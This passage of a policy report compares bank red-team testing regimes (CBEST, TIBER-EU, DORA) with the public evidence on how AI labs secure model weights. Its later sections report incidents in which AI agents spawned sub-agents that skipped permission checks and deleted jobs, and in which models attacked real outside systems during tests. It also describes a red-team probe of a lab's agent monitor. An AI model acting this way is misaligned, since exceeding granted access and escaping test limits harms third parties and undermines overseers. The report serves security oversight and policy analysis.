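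In CBEST, the firm drafts the repair plan on the regulator's template, then meets the regulator to agree on revisions. The Bank of England wants the plan to explain what the technical findings mean for the business and to record the input of the board and senior managers. It also expects the firm to apply the lessons to areas the test didn't cover. This could matter more than any single repair, because a red team that found one badly stored password in a few months has probably missed others.

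### Following up on repairs

CBEST supervisors usually track the repairs for six to 12 months, or longer if the plan requires it. The firm sends them updates and officially confirms when it has closed each action. Unless the supervisors ask for more evidence, they rely largely on the firm's word.

A firm may mark a repair as complete without solving the problem. For example, it could install a tool that searches for stored passwords and never look at the results. In its report on the 2025 tests, the Bank of England recommends checking that repairs work in practice and have reduced the firm's exposure. It also recommends oversight by risk managers and internal auditors, who are more independent than the team that made the repair but still work for the firm. The Bank offers these as examples of good practice and states that the report creates no new regulatory expectations.

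Neither the CBEST guide nor Article 13 requires the red team to try the attack again after a repair. The next full test may not show whether the repair worked, either. In the EU, it normally comes three years later and may use different scenarios. In Britain, a different company may well carry it out, because the Bank strongly encourages firms to change providers between CBESTs and will question those that don't. New testers' methods may help find other weaknesses, but they might never try the route that the firm said it had closed.

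British supervisors have no special CBEST penalty for a firm that fails to make its repairs. The Bank of England treats the repair plan like any other regulatory initiative, so supervisors would have to use their general powers, such as making the firm appoint an outside expert. They would have a better case for doing so than if the firm had declined a test, because they would have written evidence of a weakness and a deadline the firm had agreed to.

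The ECB describes follow-up in the EU more gently. It says a firm's supervisor "might" follow up on the results, and should do so "in the appropriate spirit", because the test is meant to help the firm improve. The European Commission wants supervisors to work closely with the test managers so that supervisors interpret the findings correctly.

National laws set the penalties for breaking DORA's rules. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 · Article 26*, an unofficial guide, lists maximum fines ranging from 5% of turnover in Spain to 10% in Sweden. Article 24 of DORA requires firms to have procedures for repairing the weaknesses their tests reveal and for confirming that the repairs are complete, so a firm would probably break the law by ignoring its findings altogether, though not necessarily by missing one date in its plan.

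### Why there is no pass mark

The Bank of England says CBEST is "not a pass/fail test". A pass mark would be hard to set fairly, because a well-defended bank facing an excellent red team could lose more flags than a weaker bank facing an average one. A pass mark would also give firms another reason to narrow the scope and hire lenient testers. The ECB describes tests as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments".

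Regulators still form an opinion of the firm, and testers may help them. Under the Bank's template for STAR-FS reports, testers say whether the firm's security is above, within or below the level they would expect of such a firm. This is close to a grade, but only the firm, its testers and the regulators see it.

The attestation that an EU firm receives contains no grade. In the templates in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025), the authority confirms that the firm took part in a test and that the test followed the rules. The rest gives details such as the dates, the scope and the documents the authority examined.

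Under Article 26(7) of DORA, reprinted in Cyberday's *Article 26*, the attestation exists so that authorities can recognise each other's tests, and the firm remains fully responsible for the test's impact. Under the earlier framework, the firm's board and its providers signed the attestation. The authority now signs it, which makes the attestation more independent, but it still certifies only the procedure.

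The authority examines the remediation plan, but the attestation can't confirm that the firm has carried it out, because the ECB has authorities issue the attestation once they have approved the summary and the plan. In the example, that could be in late July 2027, when the bank might have barely started on the harder repairs. An authority can therefore withhold the attestation until it gets a satisfactory plan, but can't use the attestation to make sure the firm follows the plan.

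### How other firms learn from a test

The PRA and FCA periodically compile an anonymised report on the latest CBEST tests, with input from the National Cyber Security Centre. The Bank of England shares it with firms that didn't take part, so they can look for the same weaknesses without paying for a test of their own. The Bank addresses the 2025 edition to the whole financial sector and suggests that boards use it to question the people who run their security.

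Anonymity protects the tested firms and probably makes them more willing to let regulators use their results. It also limits how much detail the report can give, because with only 13 tests, a full account of one might identify the bank. Customers and business partners can't use the report to find out how a particular bank did.

In the EU, the ECB expects each authority's testing team to look for common threats and weaknesses across its tests and pass them on in a suitable form. The team may also share anonymised findings with the TIBER-EU Knowledge Centre, which pools authorities' experience to form a picture of the whole European financial sector and can also receive comments on the testing process. The firm's teams and the providers meet to give each other feedback before the authority approves the summary and the plan. The test manager can pass this feedback on anonymously so that the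 central banks can improve the framework.

The password finding might eventually reach other banks as a general warning about storing passwords insecurely. The warning would be enough to prompt them to search their own shared files, but they would not learn whether the first bank had fixed the problem.

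## Whether the tests have made banks safer

There is good public evidence that threat-led tests reveal real weaknesses. The evidence that firms then repair them is thin and comes mostly from the authorities that run the tests. Hardly anyone has published evidence that could settle whether the tests make the financial sector harder to attack.

### What British testers keep finding

The Bank of England's yearly summaries of CBEST results are the most detailed public record. This table compares the main weaknesses reported in three of them. Only the 2025 summary gives the number of tests it covers (13).

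| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords stored where others can find them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accounts with more access than they need | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Badly configured systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Too few barriers inside the network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaps in monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff whom attackers can manipulate | Not listed, but firms published too much sensitive detail | Yes | Yes, including at helpdesks |
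| Important systems that need only a password | Yes | Yes | Not listed, but the Bank suggests adding a second check |
| Weak protection of stored data | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Trouble containing an intruder after detection | Too few specialist staff | Yes | Not listed |

The first five weaknesses appear every year. The Bank of England called weak corporate networks "a recurring issue" in 2023 and wrote in 2024 that its findings "continue to highlight gaps" in firms' basic defences.

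The 2025 summary came out on 20 January 2026, according to the Bank's own page and Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized Issue 2 2026* (2026). A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026) appeared a day later. Regulation Tomorrow dates the summary to 21 January 2025, which must be an error because the tests it covers took place during 2025.

The figure of 469 successful tactics also comes from the Bank of England, which gives it in a separate passage from the number of tests. Carl Hunt, a consultant quoted in Professional Security, combined the two numbers, probably correctly, since both passages concern the 2025 tests. However, the Bank doesn't define a successful tactic. It sorts the attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue in which a tactic is a broad aim, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. The catalogue has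 fewer than 20 tactics, so an average of 36 per test must count some of them more than once. The Bank first published this kind of data in the 2025 summary, so the figure can't show whether firms are improving.

The recurring weaknesses also reveal little about whether firms have improved. Suppose the Bank lists a weakness whenever at least two of 13 firms have it. If 60% of all firms have the weakness, it will almost certainly be listed. If the share falls to 20%, it will still be listed about three times in four. The Bank doesn't say how many firms had each weakness, so readers can't tell whether the sector has fixed most of the problem or made no progress.

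One result that did change was how firms taking a CBEST test scored their own threat intelligence work, using a questionnaire from CREST. In 2023 and 2024, they gave low scores to the everyday work of collecting and using intelligence. In 2025, most rated this as their strongest area. That may be real progress, but the firms scored themselves, and the group of firms may have been different in 2025.

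The 2023 summary also gives examples of defences that worked. Some firms had passwords that the testers couldn't crack, and some had specialists who removed the testers before they could affect an important service. The later summaries have no such lists, which may make those years look worse.

Despite these gaps, the summaries are strong evidence that testers find real weaknesses. Testers exploited the weaknesses reported in the 2025 summary on live systems, so these weaknesses were more than departures from a rulebook.

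Banks important enough for CBEST already have auditors and security teams, yet red teams still found faults such as badly stored passwords. Either the banks' own checks had missed these faults, or managers had known about them and done nothing. A bank could probably find most individual faults without a nine-month exercise, but a fault is much harder to ignore once a red team has used it to reach a payment system.

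American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* rightly concludes from the results that basic gaps persist even in the world's most regulated institutions. These gaps aren't evidence that regulation has failed. To show that, someone would have to run the same tests on lightly regulated banks and find that they did just as well.

### Whether firms carry out the repairs

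In its 2023 summary, the Bank of England says that repair plans will remain the main focus for dealing with tested firms' weaknesses. None of the three summaries reports how many repairs firms completed, how long they took or how many failed. In the 2025 summary, the Bank warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place, which it probably wouldn't mention if it rarely saw this happen.

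Testing the same firm a second time would be a good way to check the repairs made after the first test. The Netherlands reached that point early. *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience* (Hielkema and Kleijmeer, 2019) reports that every institution in the country's critical financial infrastructure had taken a test and would take another between 2019 and 2021. Hielkema and Kleijmeer both worked at the Dutch central bank, which ran the programme, and they wrote before the second round was complete. Comparing the two rounds would give better evidence than anything in the British summaries.

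Hielkema and Kleijmeer cite the firms' continued willingness to invest money, time and effort as a sign of success. This is some evidence, because the Dutch tests began as a voluntary scheme and the firms paid for them. However, a committee of Dutch financial authorities made the decision about the second round, so the firms' return is weaker evidence than if they had asked for another test themselves.

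There is some evidence that large banks are slow to act on supervisors' findings in general. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the heads of the largest euro-area banks in July 2026. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) tells them to deal "without delay" with open findings from earlier inspections, reviews and a 2024 cyber resilience stress test. Some banks had apparently left known weaknesses open long enough to worry their supervisor. Buch doesn't mention threat-led tests, and banks may be better or worse at acting on findings from those.

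Buch also says that supervisors may adjust the timetable for certain other repairs, case by case, so that banks can concentrate on the most urgent ones. This is sensible, since the same technical staff often have to make all the repairs. A finding can therefore stay open for a good reason, so a simple count of overdue repairs would be a poor measure of how seriously a bank takes its tests.

### Whether banks have become harder to attack

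The Bank of England observed in 2023 that firms with more mature security were more likely to disrupt the most sophisticated or persistent attackers in its tests. This supports part of the argument for testing, that a firm should become harder to attack when it repairs its basic faults. But the Bank compared firms with better and worse security, not the same firms before and after a test, so the better firms may already have been secure before they were tested.

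Officials who run the tests believe they work. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a financial industry seminar in March 2026, records an official's view that Denmark's tests had improved resilience at technical, organisational and strategic levels. The official also said attacks on live systems provide insights that traditional testing can't. People who have watched dozens of tests are well placed to notice such changes, but they have a stake in the programme, and the summary gives no figures.

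Denmark does have something close to a before-and-after measure. Danmarks Nationalbank, the country's central bank, surveyed the sector's cyber maturity in 2016, 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024. Testing began in January 2019, according to the bank's *TIBER-DK/TLPT*, so two surveys came before the tests and three after. Higher scores after 2019 would be encouraging, especially if tested firms improved more than others. The main problem is that firms answer the survey themselves. The bank's *The threat landscape requires continuous efforts to strengthen cyber resilience* reports that answers to one of its surveys indicate a high level of resilience with room for improvement, but many British firms might have given similar answers before their red-team tests.

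Records of real incidents would avoid the problem of self-assessment, but the EU has only just started to collect them. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026) gives the first annual count by the EU's three financial supervisory authorities. Firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm. One year of data is too little to show a trend, and the count includes failures that no attacker caused. At the March seminar, an official said that 38% of the major incidents banks report relate to changes to their own technology.

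Several more years of data would help but would be easy to misread. Tested firms are usually the largest, so they attract more attacks and have more systems that can fail. They could have more incidents than untested firms even if the tests worked very well. Attackers are also getting faster, according to an industry speaker cited by Eurofi, who said that attacks that once took weeks to prepare now take days. The number of successful attacks could therefore stay flat even if defences had improved a lot.

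An official at the seminar also said that the financial sector had not yet experienced a major cyber-attack, although the number of attacks had risen. A few years without a catastrophic attack on the financial system is only weak evidence that the tests have helped, because such attacks would be rare even without testing.

The Bank of England's three summaries and the Dutch and Danish accounts don't compare tested firms with similar untested ones or cite an independent audit of what the tests achieved. Such a comparison would be hard to make because authorities try to test all the most important firms, which leaves few similar ones untested. The EU's size thresholds might help a little, because firms just above and just below a threshold should be similar, but there are probably too few of them for a convincing result.

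Authorities could more easily publish how many serious weaknesses from the first test turned up again in the second, across all firms tested twice. Pooling several years of results would keep individual banks anonymous. The second red team would miss some old weaknesses because it took a different route, but a high rate of repeats would be a clear sign that repairs were failing.

### How many tests there are and what they cost

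By April 2023, authorities across the EU had conducted more than 100 TIBER tests, according to the ECB's *More than 100 TIBER tests conducted* (2023), or roughly 20 a year since the European framework came out in 2018. DORA will probably raise the pace. By March 2026, about 80 banking groups had received notice that they must take a test, according to Eurofi. If each took one test every three years, there would be about 27 a year, not counting tests of insurers, payment companies and trading venues.

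When the European Commission proposed DORA in 2020, it used firms' responses to a public consultation to put the cost of a test at €250,000 to €500,000, depending on the scope. The EU's financial supervisory authorities estimated the cost at 0.1% to 0.3% of a firm's total technology budget. The Commission expected DORA to extend testing to around 100 firms that had never taken such a test, at a total cost of €25 million to €50 million.

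The Commission also expected mutual recognition to save banks money. It thought a bank operating in several countries might otherwise have to take two to five similar tests, and that replacing them with a single test would save each bank between €250,000 and €2 million.

At the Commission's prices, a round of tests for 80 banking groups would cost €20 million to €40 million, or about €7 million to €13 million a year. The Commission reported that four of the EU's largest banks together planned to spend around €1.1 billion a year on cyber security. Testing all 80 groups would cost roughly 1% of what those four planned to spend. Prices have probably risen since 2020, but not by enough to make testing expensive compared with security spending.

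Regulators also have few people working on these tests. In *Rob Wassink DNB on cyber testing*, an interview by the Dutch insurers' association (Verbond van Verzekeraars), a member of the Dutch central bank's testing team said it had only nine people. Sixteen European central banks had similar teams at the time.

The Commission's estimate of the benefits is much less solid than its estimate of the costs. The Commission started with an industry estimate of what cyber incidents cost the world economy and worked out the share that falls on the EU's financial sector, which came to between $2 billion and $27 billion. It then assumed that everything in DORA, including incident reporting and the oversight of technology suppliers, would together reduce this by 10%, for a benefit of $200 million to $2.7 billion. It didn't estimate how much of the benefit would come from the tests.

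Still, the tests are cheap enough to be worthwhile even if they prevent few thefts. The Commission cites an attack that cost Banco de Chile about $10 million, which would pay for nearly 20 tests at the higher price. If 80 banks took tests and this prevented one such theft every year or so, the tests would save roughly what they cost. That is a fairly good reason to keep testing even though nobody has measured the effect, but a weaker reason to prefer red teams to other uses of the money, such as more security staff, which might also prevent thefts. The price of a test also presumably excludes fixing the weaknesses it finds, which could cost far more.

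### Rare snapshots of basic faults

Under DORA's usual schedule, a bank faces at least 12 weeks of attack every three years, or about 8% of the time, and it will install new systems and hire new people between tests. Hunt, who works for the consultancy Beyond Blue, makes the same complaint about CBEST. He also finds it striking that many of the same problems have lasted for years, including those with access management, barriers inside networks, and staff training. Buch warns that new AI models shorten the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation, so a test result goes out of date faster than it used to.

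The same problems may recur in the summaries because each summary describes different firms. The Bank of England says in its 2024 summary that the findings refer only to the firms in the latest round. If ten banks fix a network problem after one round and ten other banks turn out to have it in the next, the tests have worked for the first ten.

This is a fair defence of the individual tests, but it does little to show that the summaries work. If other firms reliably used the summaries to find the same faults in their own systems, each new group tested should have fewer basic faults. Perhaps each group does, and the Bank's lists are too coarse to show it. Or a bank may not act on a general warning about passwords until a red team has used one of that bank's passwords.

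Another possible explanation is that red teams are short of time, so they look for the easiest way in. A bank might close nine easy routes out of ten and still see the tenth in its report. As long as large firms have thousands of employees and many old systems, testers will probably keep finding and reporting basic faults, even as attacks become harder to carry out overall.

Defenders also learn lessons that stay useful after the test result is out of date. Danmarks Nationalbank describes the replay and the joint exercise after the attack as ways to anchor the learning in the firm, and Hielkema and Kleijmeer report that both teams find the replay very helpful. An analyst who has seen which warning signs they missed should be better at spotting the next intruder, even if the bank has replaced half its systems by then. How long the benefit lasts depends on whether the analyst stays and whether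 they teach their colleagues.

Some of this learning can spread to other firms. The Dutch central bank tried small, strictly confidential meetings where experts decided on the spot what to share, and shared it in person rather than in writing. According to Hielkema and Kleijmeer, people were willing to share lessons under these conditions. Such meetings can cover details that a published summary has to leave out, but they only help the firms that attend.

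Hunt proposes combining automated checks of a firm's defences with continuous monitoring of its risks and repairs. He doesn't want to abolish CBEST. He says external tests are always valuable but should add to a firm's internal testing. The Bank of England would probably agree, because it describes basic security as "a continuous effort". The Dutch central bank (DNB) offers an option in between, the Advanced Red Teaming framework. DNB says the framework is modular, so a firm can choose the scope and frequency of its tests to suit its level of security.

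Software can search for exposed passwords or missing updates every night, which no red team could do, but unlike a red team, it can't show whether an analyst will take an odd alert seriously or a manager will agree to disconnect an important system. A bank that used software to find and fix basic faults would learn more from its rare red team test, because the testers would have to spend their 12 weeks on harder attacks. If many banks did this well, the weaknesses listed in the Bank of England's yearly summaries should start to change.

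## How well AI labs protect their weights, on the public evidence

The public evidence about how well AI labs protect their weights consists mostly of what the labs write about themselves and what outsiders conclude without seeing inside. This is weaker than the evidence available to a bank's regulator, who can read what happened when testers attacked the bank's live systems. People with inside access have tested some of the labs' other safeguards, but no lab appears to have published the results of a test in which outsiders tried to take its weights. Still, most of the existing evidence suggests that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could be relied on to keep out a highly capable state, and Anthropic more or less admits this about itself.

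### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered a request for comment.

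Two former US officials criticised the labs' security on the record. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security practices, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this was well below what they would need against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs' spending on security did not match their warnings about AI, and that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

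Faisal describes level three as enough to stop cybercriminals but not governments. A lab just below that level might also lose its weights to a well-organised criminal group or an insider.

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The complaint is fair, because an outsider can't see many of the measures on RAND's lists. The reviewers may have missed defences that Anthropic doesn't advertise, but they may equally have missed weaknesses. The lack of access therefore makes the rating less certain without making it more likely to be too low.

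The objection matters most to whether Anthropic is at SL3 or slightly below it. It does little to rebut the broader finding that a capable state could get in, because Anthropic had conceded much the same in August. The case against OpenAI depends more on Rosen and the two unnamed sources.

In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports that Rosen thinks better security would require the labs to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over their suppliers and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models. That probably explains a good part of the security gap, since a lab that adopted them alone would risk falling behind its competitors. Rosen also wants the US government to give labs classified threat assessments and specialist help, which they can't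 get with money alone.

### Which attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, with an appendix on the security of its model weights. It protects them under its own standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which also covers misuse of its models. ASL-3 is separate from RAND's similarly named SL3.

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to a security blogger's commentary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several "zero-day" flaws, which are weaknesses the software's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop these attackers, and that it is investing heavily to become able to.

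The wording doesn't make clear whether it covers a state that relies on known flaws or careless staff, as many state operations probably do when they can.

Anthropic's admission about itself is good evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. Its statement about other developers is less reliable, because Anthropic presumably can't inspect their defences, and its own shortfall looks more acceptable if everybody shares it.

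The admission also fits the December rating. RAND's SL3 covers insiders with significant access, while Anthropic's standard excludes sophisticated insiders. A lab could therefore meet Anthropic's standard and still fall a little short of SL3, depending on who counts as sophisticated.

The appendix lists ten security controls, including approval by two people for access to the weights, hardware security keys for staff, and limits on how fast data can leave the network. Such speed limits suit model weights because the files are so large. Copying a two-terabyte model out would take more than two days at 10 megabytes a second, and about 23 days at one megabyte a second. The limit gives defenders more time to notice a theft, but a patient state could still copy the whole file if nobody noticed.

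Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, so readers can't tell which six have limitations or how serious those limitations are. Banks redact their CBEST reports too, but their regulator can question the testers.

Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, as it promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and they can object if the public version is misleading. But this also lets all of them read about the weaknesses, and the company's protections aren't meant to stop a sophisticated insider.

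rud.is reports that Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect. Anthropic is adding computing capacity from several providers, some with better security than others. It also thinks that attackers will benefit from better models before defences mature, and that blocking other ways to copy a model's abilities, such as distillation, makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

The worry about computing providers has some outside support. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, describes an outside assessment that found all the new AI data centres technology companies are building in the United States vulnerable to Chinese espionage. The people who wrote the assessment said an unredacted version had circulated in the Trump White House. The assessment doesn't help compare labs, though, because its finding is the same for every data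 centre.

A company can also be mistaken about its own controls. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's contractors used its models without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so nobody noticed for about 11 months and 133 million exchanges. These filters don't protect weights, but a control that does could fail in the same way, and a report written in good faith before anyone noticed would list it as working.

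### How Anthropic's promises have changed

Anthropic has narrowed its commitments on weight security twice. The first time was in May 2025, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, the only insiders it explicitly excluded from the ASL-3 security standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

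Anthropic called this revision minor, but it was substantial for protection against states. The standard used to cover an ordinary employee whom a foreign government had bribed or threatened, and it no longer does. Recruiting such an employee is one of the more obvious ways for a state to reach the weights.

Anthropic made the second change in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. In the first version, it had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. The current version took effect on 8 July 2026. This table compares its plans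 and industry recommendations on theft.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Probably security roughly in line with SL4 |
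| Replace Anthropic's own researchers, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Ambitious research projects on security, and central logs of all critical development work | Probably security roughly in line with SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

SL4, the lowest level meant to stop a leading state agency, appears only in the last column. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is for SL5, one level higher.

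Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a stronger argument about pausing than about theft, because a lab that secures its own weights removes one target whatever its competitors do. But it still has some force for theft, because strong security slows a lab down, and a state that fails to steal one lab's model may be able to steal a similar one from another.

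Anthropic would hold itself to the stricter column if it had a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. It would then delay development until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed that it had a significant lead.

Anthropic had started the research projects in the table by April 2026. It then replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the work. The projects look for unconventional ways to stop the best-resourced attackers. They may prove valuable, but a promise to do research is much easier to keep than a promise to reach a given level of security.

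On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. EconoTimes reported that training will now start in January 2027 at the earliest, and that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research. Six weeks may be long enough to close gaps that Anthropic already knows about, but it is probably too short to set up the kind of isolation that Rosen recommends.

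### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and vetted its staff more closely in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relies on the Financial Times and its unnamed sources. The company reportedly sped up this work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, allegedly trained using ChatGPT's answers. Closer vetting should make it harder for a state to steal weights through an employee.

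OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have frameworks that link security to what a model can do. In the 2025 versions, Google DeepMind recommended security levels based on RAND's scale, while OpenAI used its own categories. These frameworks describe the security each lab thinks it should have, but they aren't evidence that the lab has put it in place.

The December ratings covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, so there is less evidence about Google DeepMind. An older assessment by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, included all three. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the firm met insiders from these and other labs and concluded that some leading labs had very poor protection against espionage. Insiders know things that an outside reviewer can't see, but those who agree to talk may be the most worried. The finding is also more than two years old, and at least some of the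 labs have changed their security since.

### What people with access have tested

The closest thing to a published attack test comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In February and March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to rud.is, the tester found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about, and the company has fixed some of them. This suggests that an outsider with access can find faults that a capable company has missed. However, the test checked whether Anthropic would catch its own AI agents misbehaving, and it did not involve anyone trying to steal weights from outside.

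METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the automation of research. It saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). That is much more than an ordinary reader gets, but the review was closer to an audit than to an attack, and its subject was not the protection of weights.

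CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have also let researchers from the US and UK governments examine their models, their training data and the filters that screen requests. The researchers wanted to know how well the models resist abuse. A model could do very well in such a test even if its weights were stored on a poorly protected server.

The labs may have commissioned more relevant tests themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned to work with outside red teams and penetration testers to simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks through insiders and software suppliers. It also planned to test its physical security and to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders. These plans resemble parts of a threat-led test, but Anthropic said they were non-binding, and it didn't say how often the tests would happen or who outside the company would see the results.

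Labs have good reasons to keep their red team reports secret, and banks don't publish theirs either. But a bank's regulator learns the results, while a lab that commissions its own test can decide what, if anything, to tell outsiders.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that a public reader couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. The commentator thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust didn't request one for the August report, and says it should at least do so next time.

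Even a full review would be a limited check on weight security. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires reviewers to have expertise in evaluating dangerous capabilities in AI models, which is a different skill from breaking into a company's network. Its independence rules are fairly strict and bar reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic. But the reviewers' main task is to read the report and comment on its reasoning. They could notice if Anthropic's account of its security didn't make sense, but would have trouble detecting that a control it described had stopped working.

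### Known incidents

In the most serious publicly known case of unauthorised access to an Anthropic model in 2026, a few people at Anthropic's data-labelling contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform. They obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the discovery came from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

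The contractors could query the model but couldn't copy it. Nobody took weights or customer data, and the access ran through the contractors' platform rather than Anthropic's core network. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights. It is somewhat better evidence about detection, since this access had been possible for several weeks before anyone told the company.

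In another incident, closer to Anthropic's most valuable systems, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other computing jobs. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover the employee or the agents, so the company found out only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, although its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive systems.

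For weight security, the way Anthropic discovered this is more worrying than the damage. A thief can copy a file without deleting anything, and if the same agents had read something they shouldn't have, there might have been no sign of it.

AI agents have also broken out of the labs' tests. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its past test runs and found three incidents in which its models had attacked real outside targets. thezvi points out that Anthropic hadn't noticed them at the time.

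In these incidents, the models attacked other organisations and didn't steal weights. They matter here because an AI agent working inside a lab is a kind of insider, and a state that took control of one might not need to recruit an employee. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the company hadn't fully answered a question about which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. Without a full answer, outsiders can't judge how serious this risk is.

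No government or lab has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The December report was about exposure, not theft. RAND lists two cases, involving models from Meta and Mistral, but nobody has publicly shown that a state was behind either. Anthropic has named DeepSeek and Moonshot among Chinese labs accused of copying its models (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026), but they could have done that through distillation, without stealing the weights.

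The lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring. A lab might not notice a theft, and a lab or government that noticed one might keep quiet to protect an investigation or its reputation. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that a state had already stolen a frontier model, and a 30% chance that the public would have heard about it if one had. Hearing nothing should lower the 20% estimate only to about 15%.

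## What AI labs are already required to do, and what has been proposed

The main laws on AI labs, in California, New York and the EU, already impose some duties concerning the security of model weights. The two American laws mostly require labs to describe their security, while the EU also requires it to be "adequate". As of December 2026, none of these laws provides for an authority to order the kind of attack test that banks face. A bill in the US Congress would add outside auditors, and Anthropic has suggested that governments should eventually carry out their own test attacks on labs.

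### Four duties that are easy to confuse

A law can require a lab to publish a security policy describing how it protects its model weights, but a lab with poor security could comply by describing that security accurately.

A law can also require a lab to meet a security standard, which is a minimum level of protection. This can force a lab with weak security to improve, but somebody has to set the minimum and check whether the lab meets it.

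A duty to admit an outside reviewer deals with the checking. The reviewer can discover that a lab isn't following its own policy.

Finally, a law can let an authority order an attack test, as DORA does for financial firms. Only this duty produces direct evidence of whether an attacker could reach the weights while the lab's defenders are trying to stop them.

A single law can combine several of these duties. The main laws and proposals create the following ones for model weights:

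| Law or proposal | Duty | Who enforces it, or would | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a policy | The state's Attorney General | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a policy | The state's financial regulator and Attorney General | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Meet a standard | The European Commission | In force |
| White House testing framework | None | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Complete |
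| FRONTIER Act | Publish a policy and admit reviewers | The US Commerce Department, and federal and state Attorneys General | Bill in Congress |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Publish a policy, meet a standard, admit reviewers, and commission attack tests | A government agency | Proposal |

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the lab secures its unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

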